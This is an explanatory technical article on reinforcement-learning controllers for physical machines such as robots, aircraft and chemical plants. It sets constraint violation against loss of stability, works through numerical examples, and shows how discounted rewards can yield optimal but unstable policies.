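# Reinforcement learning in closed-loop control: constraint violation, instability and the limits of empirical evidence

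## What does reinforcement learning do inside a feedback loop?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers use it to build controllers for physical machines, most visibly walking robots, and researchers are exploring it for aircraft, fusion devices, power grids and chemical plants. Such a controller measures the machine, acts on it, measures the result and acts again, often many times a second. A slightly wrong action changes the condition from which the next action starts, so errors can die out or build up as the cycle repeats.

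A car's cruise control has all the parts of a feedback loop. Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant, which here is the car. Its state is the set of numbers that describe its condition at a given moment, in this case just its speed. The action is whatever the controller can set, which is the throttle. A disturbance is an influence the controller did not choose, such as a hill or a headwind.

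The simplest cruise control would hold the throttle at the opening that gives 25 metres per second on a flat road. This is open-loop control, in which the actions follow a plan fixed in advance, whatever the car does. Closed-loop control measures the car's speed and adjusts the throttle to correct it. "Closed loop" also refers to the plant (here, the car) and its controller together, each responding to the other.

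Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, write the dynamics of any such plant in one line:

next state = f(state, action) + disturbance

The function f describes the physics. The disturbance covers pushes from outside and, in practice, whatever f leaves out. In Vernade and colleagues' simple model of a robot joint, the disturbance term includes every nonlinear effect that the rest of the equation leaves out.

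A toy car makes the line concrete. Suppose that once a second

next speed = 0.9 × speed + 0.05 × throttle + disturbance

with the throttle in per cent. On a flat road a throttle of 50 holds 25 metres per second exactly. Now the car meets a hill that takes off 0.5 metres per second every second. With the throttle fixed at 50, the speed sinks to 20. With the feedback rule "throttle = 50 + 8 × (25 − speed)" it settles at 24, although nothing in the rule mentions hills. This is why engineers close the loop at all: feedback corrects for things nobody modelled.

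Feedback can also do harm. If the 8 is replaced with 40 and the car, back on the flat, starts 1 metre per second too slow, it will be 1.1 too fast a second later, then 1.21 too slow, then 1.33 too fast. With the fixed throttle, the same error would have shrunk by a tenth every second, so the growing swings come entirely from the controller. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from the companion site to a control textbook, lists instability among the drawbacks of feedback when it is used badly.

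One complication of real hardware is that actuators, the motors and valves that carry out the actions, have limits. The throttle in the toy example cannot go below 0 or above 100, so the swings in speed stop growing once it reaches those limits, and the car keeps swinging between about 23.7 and 26.3 metres per second indefinitely. On a hill that slows the car by 3 metres per second every second, full throttle sustains only 20 metres per second, so no controller can hold 25.

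The other complication is that a digital controller samples its measurements at fixed instants and holds its action in between. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical arrangement for a humanoid. The learned controller runs 50 times a second and sets target positions for the joints, while a simple conventional controller runs 500 times a second and turns those targets into torques. If someone shoves the robot just after the learned controller takes a measurement, that controller cannot respond for up to 20 milliseconds, and only the conventional controller can react in the meantime. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) reports that locomotion controllers generally run at about 50 to 200 cycles a second and actuator controllers at 200 to 1,000.

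### Learning a policy by trial

The policy is the rule that maps what the controller observes to an action. In the toy car it was a formula with one adjustable number. In reinforcement learning it is usually a neural network, though a small one by current standards. Frey and colleagues put locomotion policies below 10 million parameters, because the network has to compute an action within each cycle.

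Training needs a reward function, written by the designer, that scores what happened after every step. In Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, a humanoid robot earns reward for matching the commanded walking speed and turning rate, for lifting its feet properly and for every step on which it has not fallen. It loses reward for leaning, crossing its feet, extreme joint positions and jerky commands. The whole reward function has fewer than ten terms, while older designs often had more than twenty.

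The return is the total reward over a run, and most algorithms weight it by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. A small change in γ can greatly change how much later rewards count. Seo and colleagues found that a γ of 0.97 worked well for walking at a commanded speed and 0.99 for the harder task of copying a human dance. A reward 100 steps away, which is two seconds for a policy that acts 50 times a second, keeps about 5 per cent of its weight at 0.97 and about 37 per cent at 0.99.

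The network starts with random parameters and produces more or less random actions. The algorithm adds some variation to those actions, compares the resulting return with a predicted return, and adjusts the parameters to make actions that did better than predicted more likely. It repeats this for millions of steps. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the return, so they can evaluate an action before the run ends. Most experiments on control use either proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual choice for robots, or soft actor-critic (SAC), which needs fewer trials because it reuses old data.

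A real robot would break before completing millions of steps of this, so the trials run in a simulator. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* reports 4,096 simulated robots running in parallel. Seo and colleagues trained a humanoid to walk over rough ground in 15 minutes on a single graphics card, with simulated shoves every few seconds. They also varied the friction, masses and delays from one simulated robot to the next. This technique, domain randomisation, gives the policy a better chance of working on a real robot that matches none of the simulated ones exactly. However, Frey and colleagues note that it produces an average solution that fits no particular robot best.

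The trained network usually goes onto the hardware with no further training, so the closed loop that matters, the one with the real machine in it, first exists after learning has ended. Any remaining difference between simulator and plant, called the simulation gap, becomes apparent only then. Seo and colleagues describe the normal cycle as deploying a policy, finding the simulator's errors, correcting them and training again.

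### Why engineers want learned controllers

The established alternative for difficult machines is model predictive control. At every step, it uses a model of the machine to predict its upcoming motion, computes the best sequence of actions and applies only the first. The designer can write limits such as "this joint stays below 90 degrees" directly into the calculation. But someone has to supply the model, and the computer has to finish the calculation before the next action is due.

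Both requirements are hard to meet for legged robots. A foot on the ground and a foot in the air obey different equations, so a planner has to decide which feet touch down and when. Four feet allow 16 combinations at each instant, or about a trillion schedules over ten instants. *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026) explains that planners usually simplify the model or use rules of thumb until the problem can be solved in the time available. A learned policy doesn't need a schedule, because it outputs joint commands and the pattern of footfalls emerges from them. Frey and colleagues write that simplified models make controllers less robust on difficult terrain, where policies trained in simulation have coped better.

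Processes in chemical plants change slowly enough to leave time for calculation, but building a sufficiently detailed model takes a lot of work. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) gives this as a reason to consider reinforcement learning, but lists its need for large amounts of data and its handling of constraints as weaknesses.

That second weakness is a serious one for a chemical plant, and it follows from what reinforcement learning sets out to do.

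### Average return against stability and limits

Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest average return. Control engineers first check whether the closed loop is stable, which roughly means that the machine stays near its target and that small disturbances cause only small errors. They also check that the machine respects its constraints, such as limits on temperature, distance and torque, before they consider performance. Vernade and colleagues, who come from both fields, write in their tutorial that control has historically treated optimality as secondary to stability, while reinforcement learning is "almost synonymous with seeking optimality".

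They trace the difference to the fields' origins. Reinforcement learning developed in simulators, where a crash does no damage and researchers judge a method by its benchmark scores. Control developed on physical plants, and a contribution there typically comes with a mathematical guarantee. Buşoniu, de Bruin and colleagues drew much the same contrast eight years earlier in *Reinforcement learning for control* (2018). They wrote that artificial intelligence researchers take the reward, which can represent anything, as a given part of the problem, while control researchers mostly use it to express the stability requirement.

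The standard objective includes neither stability nor constraints. A designer has to put them into the reward, and *Stabilization Learning* (2026) observes that this usually turns a constraint into a penalty. A policy that sometimes violates the constraint can then still have the higher average reward. Suppose a cautious policy earns 100 on every run, while a faster one earns 110 on 99 runs out of 100 and nothing on the remaining one, when the robot falls. The faster policy averages 108.9, so it ranks higher unless the designer subtracts more than 890 points for a fall. If it falls only once in 1,000 runs, the penalty has to exceed 9,890. The penalty needed therefore depends on how often the robot would fall, which the designer does not know beforehand.

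This does not mean that learned policies are generally unstable, since a good reward often produces stability as a by-product. Seo and colleagues' humanoids stay upright partly because a fall ends the run and forfeits all the reward that would have followed. But nothing in the objective requires stability, so establishing it takes separate work. Frey and colleagues still describe verifying the safety of legged-robot controllers as an open problem, with a wide gap between what the robots can do and what anyone can guarantee.

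### Two things called instability

In papers on reinforcement learning, "instability" usually means that the learning curve fluctuates, collapses or differs from run to run during training. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, changing only the random seed. On a task where the policy must swing a pendulum upright, 30 per cent of the PPO runs failed. On another, where a simulated walker must stand up, the PPO runs scored from about 200 to about 900 points out of a possible 1,000.

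In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) deliberately provoked a collapse by sharply raising the learning rate for a moment in the middle of training. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the network's parameters. On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, PPO never recovered, while SAC and a similar algorithm, TD3, kept learning. Seo and colleagues are also referring to the learning process when they write that an earlier version of their method had "training instabilities".

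Control engineers use "instability" differently, to mean that a machine's motion grows or never settles, as with the toy car when its correction is set too high. This can happen even when the policy is fixed. Buşoniu and colleagues warn against confusing the two meanings, and they reserve "convergence" for the behaviour of the learning algorithm.

Stable training does not guarantee stable control. A training run with a smooth learning curve may end in a policy that makes a robot arm tremble, while an erratic run may at some point produce a policy that controls the arm well, which the engineer can save and use. Tanaka and Mahmood measured return and did not analyse the pendulum's motion, so their result does not show whether the pendulum was stable in the 70 per cent of runs that did not fail.

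The two meanings of "instability" are connected in one case. *MAD* (2025), a paper on policies that guarantee stability by construction, points out that a randomly initialised policy may well make the closed loop unstable, and that the resulting wild motion can disrupt the learning. From here on, "instability" refers to the machine's motion, not to the learning.

### When control is safety-critical

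Buşoniu and colleagues call stability analysis crucial in "safety-related and potentially hazardous applications", such as robots that work with people, autonomous robots and power plants. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, argue that the presence of people and expensive equipment is a reason to demand strong guarantees both during and after learning. Based on these cases, a workable definition is that control is safety-critical when a failure of the loop can injure someone or do damage that resetting the system cannot undo. Video games fall outside this definition because an unstable policy there only loses points.

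Whether a policy is hazardous depends far more on the plant and its surroundings than on the algorithm. A walking policy that poses little danger on a padded laboratory floor can injure people on a crowded staircase. Speed adds to the hazard because a policy that acts 50 times a second makes about twelve decisions in the quarter of a second a supervisor needs to reach for the stop button.

Kushwaha and Biron call an action "unsafe" if it leads to a constraint violation or instability, either of which can occur without the other.

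## How does breaking a constraint differ from losing stability?

A constraint sorts the plant's states into allowed and forbidden ones, so a single measurement can show that a machine has broken it. Stability is a property of the motion: after a disturbance, the closed loop either returns towards its target or does not. To define both precisely, take a policy π that no longer changes and leave disturbances aside for the moment. With x(t) for the state at step t, the dynamics become

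x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

and the starting state determines everything that follows.

### Staying within limits

Designers usually write each constraint as a function g of the state that is zero or negative while the limit holds. For a reactor that must not exceed 120 °C, g(x) is the temperature minus 120. The safe set S contains the states that satisfy all m constraints:

S = {x : g₁(x) ≤ 0, …, gₘ(x) ≤ 0}

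Knowing that the plant is in S now does not settle where it will be a second later. For that, engineers use forward invariance. A set C is forward invariant if

x(0) ∈ C implies x(t) ∈ C for all t ≥ 0

This means that a system that starts in C never leaves it. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) equates safety with this property. For a machine that moves continuously, it is enough to check the boundary of the set. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, recall a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s: a set with a smooth boundary is forward invariant exactly when the motion at every boundary point heads inwards or along the boundary.

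Ames and colleagues also use a distinction from computer science between safety, which means that bad things do not happen, and liveness, which means that good things eventually do. Forward invariance is a safety property, and reaching a target is a liveness property. They argue that control research had long focused far more on liveness than on safety.

### Settling at a target

An equilibrium xₑ is a state at which the closed loop stays if nothing disturbs it:

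xₑ = f(xₑ, π(xₑ))

The toy car on a flat road has an equilibrium at 25 metres per second. A pendulum has one hanging straight down and another balanced straight up. An equilibrium is not necessarily stable, since a small push makes the upright pendulum fall.

What the upright pendulum lacks is Lyapunov stability, which the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov defined in 1892. An equilibrium has it if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that

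|x(0) − xₑ| < δ implies |x(t) − xₑ| < ε for all t ≥ 0

Pick any tolerance ε, however tight, and some starting distance δ will keep the system within that tolerance forever. A frictionless pendulum hanging down passes this test, although it never stops swinging. Asymptotic stability adds that states starting close enough also converge:

x(t) → xₑ as t → ∞

Convergence alone does not make a system stable. For example, a rotating joint might respond to even the slightest forward nudge by turning through a full circle before coming to rest at its target. It always converges, but starting close to the target does not ensure that it stays close. On real hardware, noise and small disturbances never stop, so engineers often settle for practical stability, in which the state converges to a neighbourhood of the target.

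Both definitions concern starting states near the equilibrium. The region of attraction R describes how far the convergence extends:

R = {x(0) : x(t) → xₑ as t → ∞}

*Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) gives an example with a single number x whose rate of change is −x + x³. Between −1 and 1, the −x term is larger and the state returns to zero, so this interval is the region of attraction. Beyond it, the cubic term is larger and the state diverges. Tedrake then multiplies the cubic term by an uncertain factor between 0.75 and 1.5, which shrinks the region where convergence is certain to about ±0.82. If the factor is 1 in the simulator and 1.5 in the plant, then from a start at 0.9 the simulated system always recovers and the real one diverges.

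Actuator limits also shrink the region. Stein (2003) explains in *Respect the Unstable* that no controller with bounded actuators can stabilise an unstable plant from every starting state, because even the strongest available correction cannot reverse a large enough error. His example is the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings that was highly unstable without its computers. In simulations that limited how fast the control surfaces could move, the aircraft followed small commands. Somewhat larger commands pushed the surfaces to that limit, and a slight further increase made the aircraft diverge.

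Nobody can simulate every starting state, so proofs of stability go through a Lyapunov function instead. This is a function V of the state with

V(xₑ) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every other x

V behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction, which falls until the pendulum hangs still. For the toy car on the flat, V can be the squared speed error. With a correction factor of 8, the error halves each second, so V falls by three quarters and the car converges to 25. With a factor of 40, the error is multiplied by −1.1 each second, so V grows by 21 per cent. In continuous time, the requirement that V fall at each step becomes a requirement that its rate of change be negative. In the cubic example, Tedrake uses V = ½x², whose rate of change is −x² + x⁴. This is negative for every x between −1 and 1 except zero, which proves the region of attraction without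 computing any trajectories.

### Four combinations

A robot arm that swings before it settles shows stability without constraint satisfaction. Engineers describe such swinging with the damping ratio ζ, which is 0 for an arm that oscillates forever and 1 for one that has just enough damping not to overshoot. When a standard second-order system (roughly, a mass on a spring with friction) starts at rest and receives a command to move to a new target, it overshoots by a fraction

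exp(−πζ / √(1 − ζ²))

of the distance, a formula that lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* derive exactly. At ζ = 0.2 this is 53 per cent. If a wall stands at 120 per cent of the distance, the arm hits it on the first swing. Without the wall, its next forward swing would peak at 115 per cent, and it would then settle at the target. The closed loop is asymptotically stable from every starting state, and it breaks the limit anyway.

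The reverse case needs more care, because a test can easily mistake it for safety. Take

x(t+1) = 1.01 x(t)

with x(0) = 0.01 and the constraint that x must stay at or below 1. The state grows by 1 per cent per step. After 200 steps it has reached 0.073, and a test of that length would record no violation and a wide margin. The state passes the limit at step 463, which is just over nine seconds into the run for a policy that acts 50 times a second. The equilibrium at zero is unstable from the first step.

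This system eventually breaks its limit, but an unstable system doesn't have to. The toy car with a correction factor of 40 is also unstable, but the throttle's limits cap the swings in its speed. If the car has to stay between 20 and 30 metres per second, then from any speed in that range its next speed lies between 23 and 27. A car that starts in the range therefore never leaves it, which makes the range forward invariant even though the equilibrium in the middle is unstable.

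| | Stable at its target | Unstable at its target |
|---|---|---|
| Stays within its limits | Arm with damping ratio 0.5: overshoots by 16%, then settles | Toy car with correction factor 40: swings between 23.7 and 26.3 m/s forever, with limits of 20 and 30 |
| Breaks a limit | Arm with damping ratio 0.2: peaks at 153% of the target when the limit is 120%, then settles | x(t+1) = 1.01 x(t): looks harmless for 200 steps, passes its limit at step 463 |

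*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes stability as a stronger condition than invariance. This is consistent with the arm in the lower left cell. A stable equilibrium has forward invariant sets around it, but their shape depends on the dynamics and the wall's position does not, so an invariant set can extend past the wall.

Some tasks need a third kind of requirement, called recurrence. *Filtering for Liveness* (van Wijk, Ong and colleagues, 2026) considers a drone that can determine its position only in certain separate stretches of its route. Requiring forward invariance or convergence to a point would trap the drone in the first stretch. Recurrence instead requires the drone to return to one of these stretches within a set time. It suits limits that a machine can break briefly without harm, but not limits such as avoiding a wall.

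### Within the limits and already lost

A car travels at 30 metres per second towards an obstacle 40 metres ahead. It has no room to steer around it, and its brakes can slow it by at most 8 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

v² / (2a) = 30² / (2 × 8) ≈ 56 metres

The only constraint is that the car must not touch the obstacle, and the car satisfies it now. With the brakes fully on, the car will continue to satisfy the constraint for another 1.7 seconds, then hit the obstacle at about 16 metres per second. A policy that acts 50 times a second makes about 87 decisions in that time, and none of them can prevent the collision.

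Rearranging the formula shows that the car can stop within a distance d from any speed up to √(2 × 8 × d), which is about 25 metres per second at 40 metres. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same kind of boundary for a car approaching a wall. They also describe two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart. A wingman slightly more than 30 metres away can be closing too fast to turn, climb or descend in time.

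The states that are not yet lost form the viability kernel:

K = {x : some sequence of permitted actions keeps x(t) in S for all t ≥ 0}

K is the largest part of the safe set S that any controller can make forward invariant. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) notes that from a state outside K, the system reaches failure in finite time. Van Wijk and colleagues observe that when actuators have limits, a controller is unlikely to be able to keep all of S invariant. A claim that a controller is safe must therefore refer to K or a smaller invariant set, and listing the limits is only the first step. The terms can be confusing because Hobbs and colleagues call S the "constraint set" and reserve "safe set" for its invariant part.

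*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) defines a policy's feasible set as the states from which that policy keeps satisfying the constraints. This set may cover only part of K. Suppose a learned driving policy never brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared. From 30 metres per second, it needs 112 metres to stop. With 80 metres of road left, it will crash, although a policy that used the full brakes would stop with 24 metres to spare.

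Lost states also weaken the penalties that designers write into rewards. If the penalty applies only at the collision, 87 steps after the collision became unavoidable, a discount factor of 0.97 reduces its weight to about 7 per cent. *Viability of Future Actions* points out that penalising unviable states earlier allows smaller penalties. But to do this, the designer has to know which states are unviable.

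Computing the exact set of lost states is difficult for most machines. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) warn that it can be intractable. For sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case.

*Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026), which concerns humanoid acrobatics, replaces the exact set with a probability. At every control step, the method estimates how likely the robot is to avoid failure over the next H steps if it continues the stunt and if it switches to an abort policy. The estimates come from simulated runs with varied physics and injected disturbances. Starting those runs from the states in which the robot would actually switch to each policy affected the switching decision more than the predictor's architecture, history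 length and sensors combined. The forecast covers only H steps, and any errors in the simulator carry over to it, though there may be no better option for a robot in mid-somersault.

### When one proof covers both

A Lyapunov function V can show both stability and constraint satisfaction. Here, a level set of V contains all states where V is at most some number c. Since V decreases along every trajectory, a trajectory that starts in the level set stays there. If the level set also lies inside the safe set, every trajectory that starts in it satisfies the constraints and converges to the equilibrium.

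Hobbs and colleagues work through a case with two variables, the position p and velocity v of an object moving along a line. The limits require both to stay between −1 and 1, and the controller sets the acceleration to −p − v. They take

V = 1.2p² + 0.2pv + 1.1v²

Differentiating V along the motion gives −0.2p² − 2v², which is negative except when the system is at rest at position zero. The set V ≤ 1 is an ellipse that extends to about 0.92 in position and 0.96 in velocity, so it fits inside the limits. Every trajectory that starts in the ellipse therefore stays within the limits and converges to rest at zero.

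The ellipse covers about 69 per cent of the permitted square. Some of the rest should be excluded, since an object at position 0.9 with velocity 0.9 is within both limits but will cross the position limit almost at once. But the proof also leaves out an object standing still at position 1, where V is 1.2, although the controller would bring it back without breaking either limit. Ames and colleagues explain that a Lyapunov function is this restrictive because it makes every smaller level set invariant too, which rules out even harmless excursions away from the target. This objection led to control barrier functions, which protect only the outer boundary.

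Stability can also help safety by making an invariant set robust to disturbances. A parked vehicle stays parked, and an aircraft on a perfect holding circle stays on it, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that such sets often have no thickness, so even the smallest push takes the system out of them. They recommend showing that nearby states return to the set. The same idea applies to a whole region. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* notes that an asymptotically stable set is necessarily forward invariant, and that in practice engineers often want asymptotic stability, the stronger property. If an unmodelled gust knocks the state out of the set, invariance alone does not guarantee that it will return, whereas stability brings it back if the gust has not carried it too far.

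### Alarms, repairs and the off switch

A monitor can detect a violation by comparing one measurement with one limit. Stability concerns all future time, so no finite recording can confirm it, as the 200-step test above shows. An alarm for instability has to track a trend, such as successively larger swings or a Lyapunov function that has stopped falling. To prevent a violation, an alarm has to sound before the limit is reached. For the car at 30 metres per second, it has to sound before the distance falls to 56 metres.

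Setting either alarm to go off early can end runs that would have succeeded. This happened in the acrobatics work, where triggers based on how far the robot had strayed from its planned motion fired on deviations that it often survives.

The two failures also need different repairs. The arm with damping ratio 0.2 can avoid the wall without any change to its controller if the operator commands 70 per cent of the distance first and the rest after the arm has settled. The peaks are then 107 and 116 per cent of the full distance. Rescheduling does not help the toy car with a correction factor of 40, because the fault lies in its feedback rule. The factor must fall below 38 before errors shrink again. When a policy breaks a limit, blocking the last action before the violation is not enough. Kresse and colleagues stress that the action responsible may lie many steps earlier, so their repair method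 searches backwards from the failure until it finds a point where a different choice still leads to safety.

Instability and constraint violation occurred together in one experiment with a real robot arm. *Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained policies that adjust how stiffly the arm resists being pushed, for tasks that included handing an object to a person. The study tracked an eigenvalue that must stay negative for its stability guarantee to hold. When training did not enforce this condition, the eigenvalue turned positive, but the cost still converged normally, so the learning curve gave no warning. A positive value means only that the guarantee no longer holds, but on the hardware the arm followed unstable trajectories and collided with its surroundings. A monitor that checked only for collisions would have detected them but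 not the instability that caused them.

How much stability a machine needs depends on what it is doing. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driver-assistance system. While engineers drive the car to collect data, respecting the constraints may be enough. When the system is keeping the car in its lane, the car should also converge to the planned path. A car that weaves endlessly between the lane markings violates no constraint, but the constant correction can wear out the actuators.

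Whether it is safe to switch the controller off when an alarm sounds depends on the plant. A delivery robot can brake and stand still. Hobbs and colleagues note that aircraft able to land vertically can also come to rest in a safe place, while a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying and needs something like a holding circle as its fallback. A humanoid robot that loses power to its joints in mid-stride falls over. The X-29 is an extreme case. The growth rate that Stein reports implies that a small pitch error would have doubled about every 0.12 seconds without control, so switching off the flight computers would have meant losing the aircraft. Its builders gave it three digital control channels and, in case those failed together, three analogue ones running much simpler control laws.

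## Can a controller be optimal for its reward and still unstable?

The discount factor can make a controller unstable even when its policy is exactly optimal for its reward. This can happen with a single state variable and a perfect model, so it doesn't require a simulation gap or poor training. The effect is easiest to see in the linear-quadratic problem, a textbook problem with an exact solution.

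### When the optimal cost proves stability

In a linear-quadratic problem, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action, and each step incurs a cost that is quadratic in both. (Control engineers minimise a cost where reinforcement learning maximises a reward, but one is simply the other with its sign reversed.) With one state x and one action u, the plant and the cost per step are

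x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t)

ℓ(x, u) = q x² + r u²

The number q sets the penalty for being away from the target at zero, and r sets the penalty for acting. With several states, matrices A, B, Q and R replace the four numbers. The best policy is linear, u = Kx, and the Riccati equation gives K exactly.

Let J(x) be the lowest possible total cost from state x, without discounting. This total consists of the cost of the current step plus the lowest total from the next state:

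J(x(t)) = ℓ(x(t), u(t)) + J(x(t+1))

So J falls at each step by the cost of that step. If every state except the target has a positive cost, J falls until the plant reaches the target. Vernade and colleagues point out that this makes the optimal cost a Lyapunov function, which gives the designer a stability proof without a separate search.

In an example with a = 1.2, b = 1, q = 0.01 and r = 1, the plant's error grows by 20 per cent a step without control. The optimal undiscounted policy is u = −0.384x, which multiplies the error by 0.816 at every step, and J(x) = 0.471x². Starting from x = 1, the first step has a cost of 0.158, and J falls by the same amount, from 0.471 to 0.313.

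### How discounting breaks the argument

With a discount factor, the equation becomes

J(x(t)) = ℓ(x(t), u(t)) + γ J(x(t+1))

Solving for the change in J gives

J(x(t+1)) − J(x(t)) = [(1 − γ) J(x(t)) − ℓ(x(t), u(t))] / γ

With a discount factor γ, the total expected future cost J falls from one step to the next only if the current step's cost exceeds (1 − γ)J. When most of the cost lies in the future, J can rise even under an optimal policy.

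The optimum still guarantees something. Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*, find out what by rescaling the state and the action:

x̂(t) = γ^(t/2) x(t) and û(t) = γ^(t/2) u(t)

Because the cost is quadratic, the discounted cost γᵗℓ(x, u) equals the undiscounted cost ℓ(x̂, û). The rescaled state follows

x̂(t+1) = √γ (a x̂(t) + b û(t))

The discounted problem for the real plant is therefore the same as the undiscounted problem for an imaginary plant, in which √γ multiplies both a and b. The Lyapunov argument works for the imaginary plant, so the optimal policy stabilises that one:

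√γ |a + bK| < 1, or equivalently |a + bK| < 1/√γ

The real closed loop multiplies its state by a + bK at every step and is stable only if the size of this factor is below 1. The guarantee allows the state to grow by up to 29 per cent a step at γ = 0.6 and by up to 0.5 per cent at γ = 0.99.

### An optimal policy that lets the error grow

For the plant above with γ = 0.6, the Riccati equation gives the optimal policy u = −0.042x. The error then grows by a factor of 1.16 per step, so the closed loop is unstable. With γ = 0.99, the optimal policy is u = −0.377x and the closed loop is stable, because the error is multiplied by 0.82 at each step.

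The discounted costs from x = 1 at γ = 0.6 show why the unstable policy wins:

| Policy | Error multiplied per step by | Discounted cost at γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| u = −0.042x (optimal at γ = 0.6) | 1.16 | 0.060 |
| u = 0 (no action) | 1.20 | 0.074 |
| u = −0.377x (optimal at γ = 0.99) | 0.82 | 0.256 |

Stabilising the plant takes control effort now to reduce later costs, which discounting gives little weight. Under the optimal policy, the error after 20 steps is 19 times its starting value, and that step's cost is about 356 times the first step's. Discounting reduces this to 1.3 per cent of the first step's cost. Every linear policy that stabilises the plant has a discounted cost above 0.125, more than twice the optimum. Better training would not fix the instability, because it would bring the learned policy closer to the optimal one, which is unstable.

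For a plant with a above 1, b = 1 and r = 1, the Riccati equation also gives the exact value that γ must exceed for the optimal closed loop to be stable:

γ* = (a − 1) / (q + a(a − 1))

For this plant, γ* is 0.8. The formula shows that a designer can also restore stability by raising q, the penalty for deviating from the target. Raising q from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers γ* to 0.59, so the optimal policy at γ = 0.6 becomes stable, but only barely.

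Ku, Athans and Varaiya (1977), in *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle*, had already described a more extreme case, in plants whose parameters vary randomly from step to step. If the parameters vary too much, no linear feedback can stop the average of x² from growing. A discounted problem may still have an optimal solution, because the discount keeps the total cost finite. A finite cost is therefore no evidence that the plant can be stabilized. Ku and colleagues called for a separate stability analysis, but they also wrote that optimality and stability do not conflict when the parameters are certain, which the example above contradicts.

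### A stable plant that the optimum destabilises

The plant in the scalar example was unstable to begin with, and the controller did too little about it. de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, give an example with two states in which the optimal controller does active harm. The plant is

A = [−0.97, 0; 3.88, 0.97], B = [2; −1]

where a semicolon starts a new row. The cost per step is 2x₁² + 3x₂² + 5u². With several states, the eigenvalues of the closed-loop matrix play the part of the growth factor, and all of them must have a size below 1. Without any control they are −0.97 and 0.97, so the plant settles by itself. With the optimal controller it is unstable for every γ between 0.02 and 0.12.

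When γ is below 0.02, the controller does almost nothing and the plant stays stable. Above 0.12, the controller takes enough of the future into account to stabilise the plant. Raising γ is therefore not always an improvement, although values this low are rare in practice.

Anyone who knows A and B can compute the eigenvalues, but De Brusse and colleagues want conditions based on J because learning algorithms estimate J. An older condition, the inequality ℓ > (1 − γ)J from above, requires J to fall at every step. In their example, it holds only when γ is at least 0.97. Their new condition rules out eigenvalues of magnitude 1 or more without requiring J to fall, and it holds when γ is at least 0.30. They also show that adding a suitable quadratic term to J gives an exact condition.

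The older condition is so strict because J can rise temporarily in a stable system with several states. Gaitsgory and colleagues found such a rise in another two-state plant at γ = 0.334, where the eigenvalues have magnitude 0.949. Proof conditions can be stricter than stability requires even with one state, as an example in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) shows. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) narrows the gap in that example by requiring only that a weighted average over several steps falls.

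| Plant | Optimal closed loop is stable for | A proof condition covers |
|---|---|---|
| x(t+1) = 2x + u, cost x² + u² | γ above 0.333 | γ above 0.809 (Postoyan and colleagues); above 0.623 with a two-step average (Long and colleagues) |
| Two-state plant of Gaitsgory and colleagues | γ from about 0.312 | γ above 0.846; above 0.334 if the optimal policy is known |
| Two-state plant of de Brusse and colleagues | γ below 0.02 or above 0.12 | γ from 0.97 (older condition); from 0.30 (new condition) |

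Failing one of these conditions is therefore weak evidence of instability. A policy trained at γ = 0.9 may be stable even though the available proof only covers values from 0.97 up.

### The discount factor in seconds

Most robot policies use a γ of 0.97 or more, but this does not necessarily rule out the instability seen in the examples, because γ applies per step and the time it covers depends on how long a step lasts. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which engineers treat as the effective horizon in steps. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, which is one second for a controller that runs at 100 Hz and 100 minutes for a chemical plant with one action a minute.

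Now take a plant that drifts away slowly:

x(t+1) = 1.002 x(t) + u(t), with cost 0.000001x² + u²

At each step, the penalty for the control action needed to hold the error constant is four times the penalty for the error itself, as in the first example. Without control, the error doubles every 347 steps, or 3.5 seconds at 100 Hz. The formula gives γ* = 0.9975, so at γ = 0.99 the optimal policy lets the error grow by 0.18 per cent a step. In a one-second test, the error would grow by about 20 per cent, which might well pass as normal behaviour.

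A policy that is optimal for a discounted reward is less likely to leave a fast instability uncorrected than a slow one. Without control, the X-29's pitch error would have doubled eight times within a one-second horizon. In a linear-quadratic problem, the bound of 1/√γ means that the error under the optimal policy cannot keep doubling faster than about once every 1.4 horizons. Instability is mainly a danger in slow processes, such as a gradual build-up of heat, when the controller acts many times a second.

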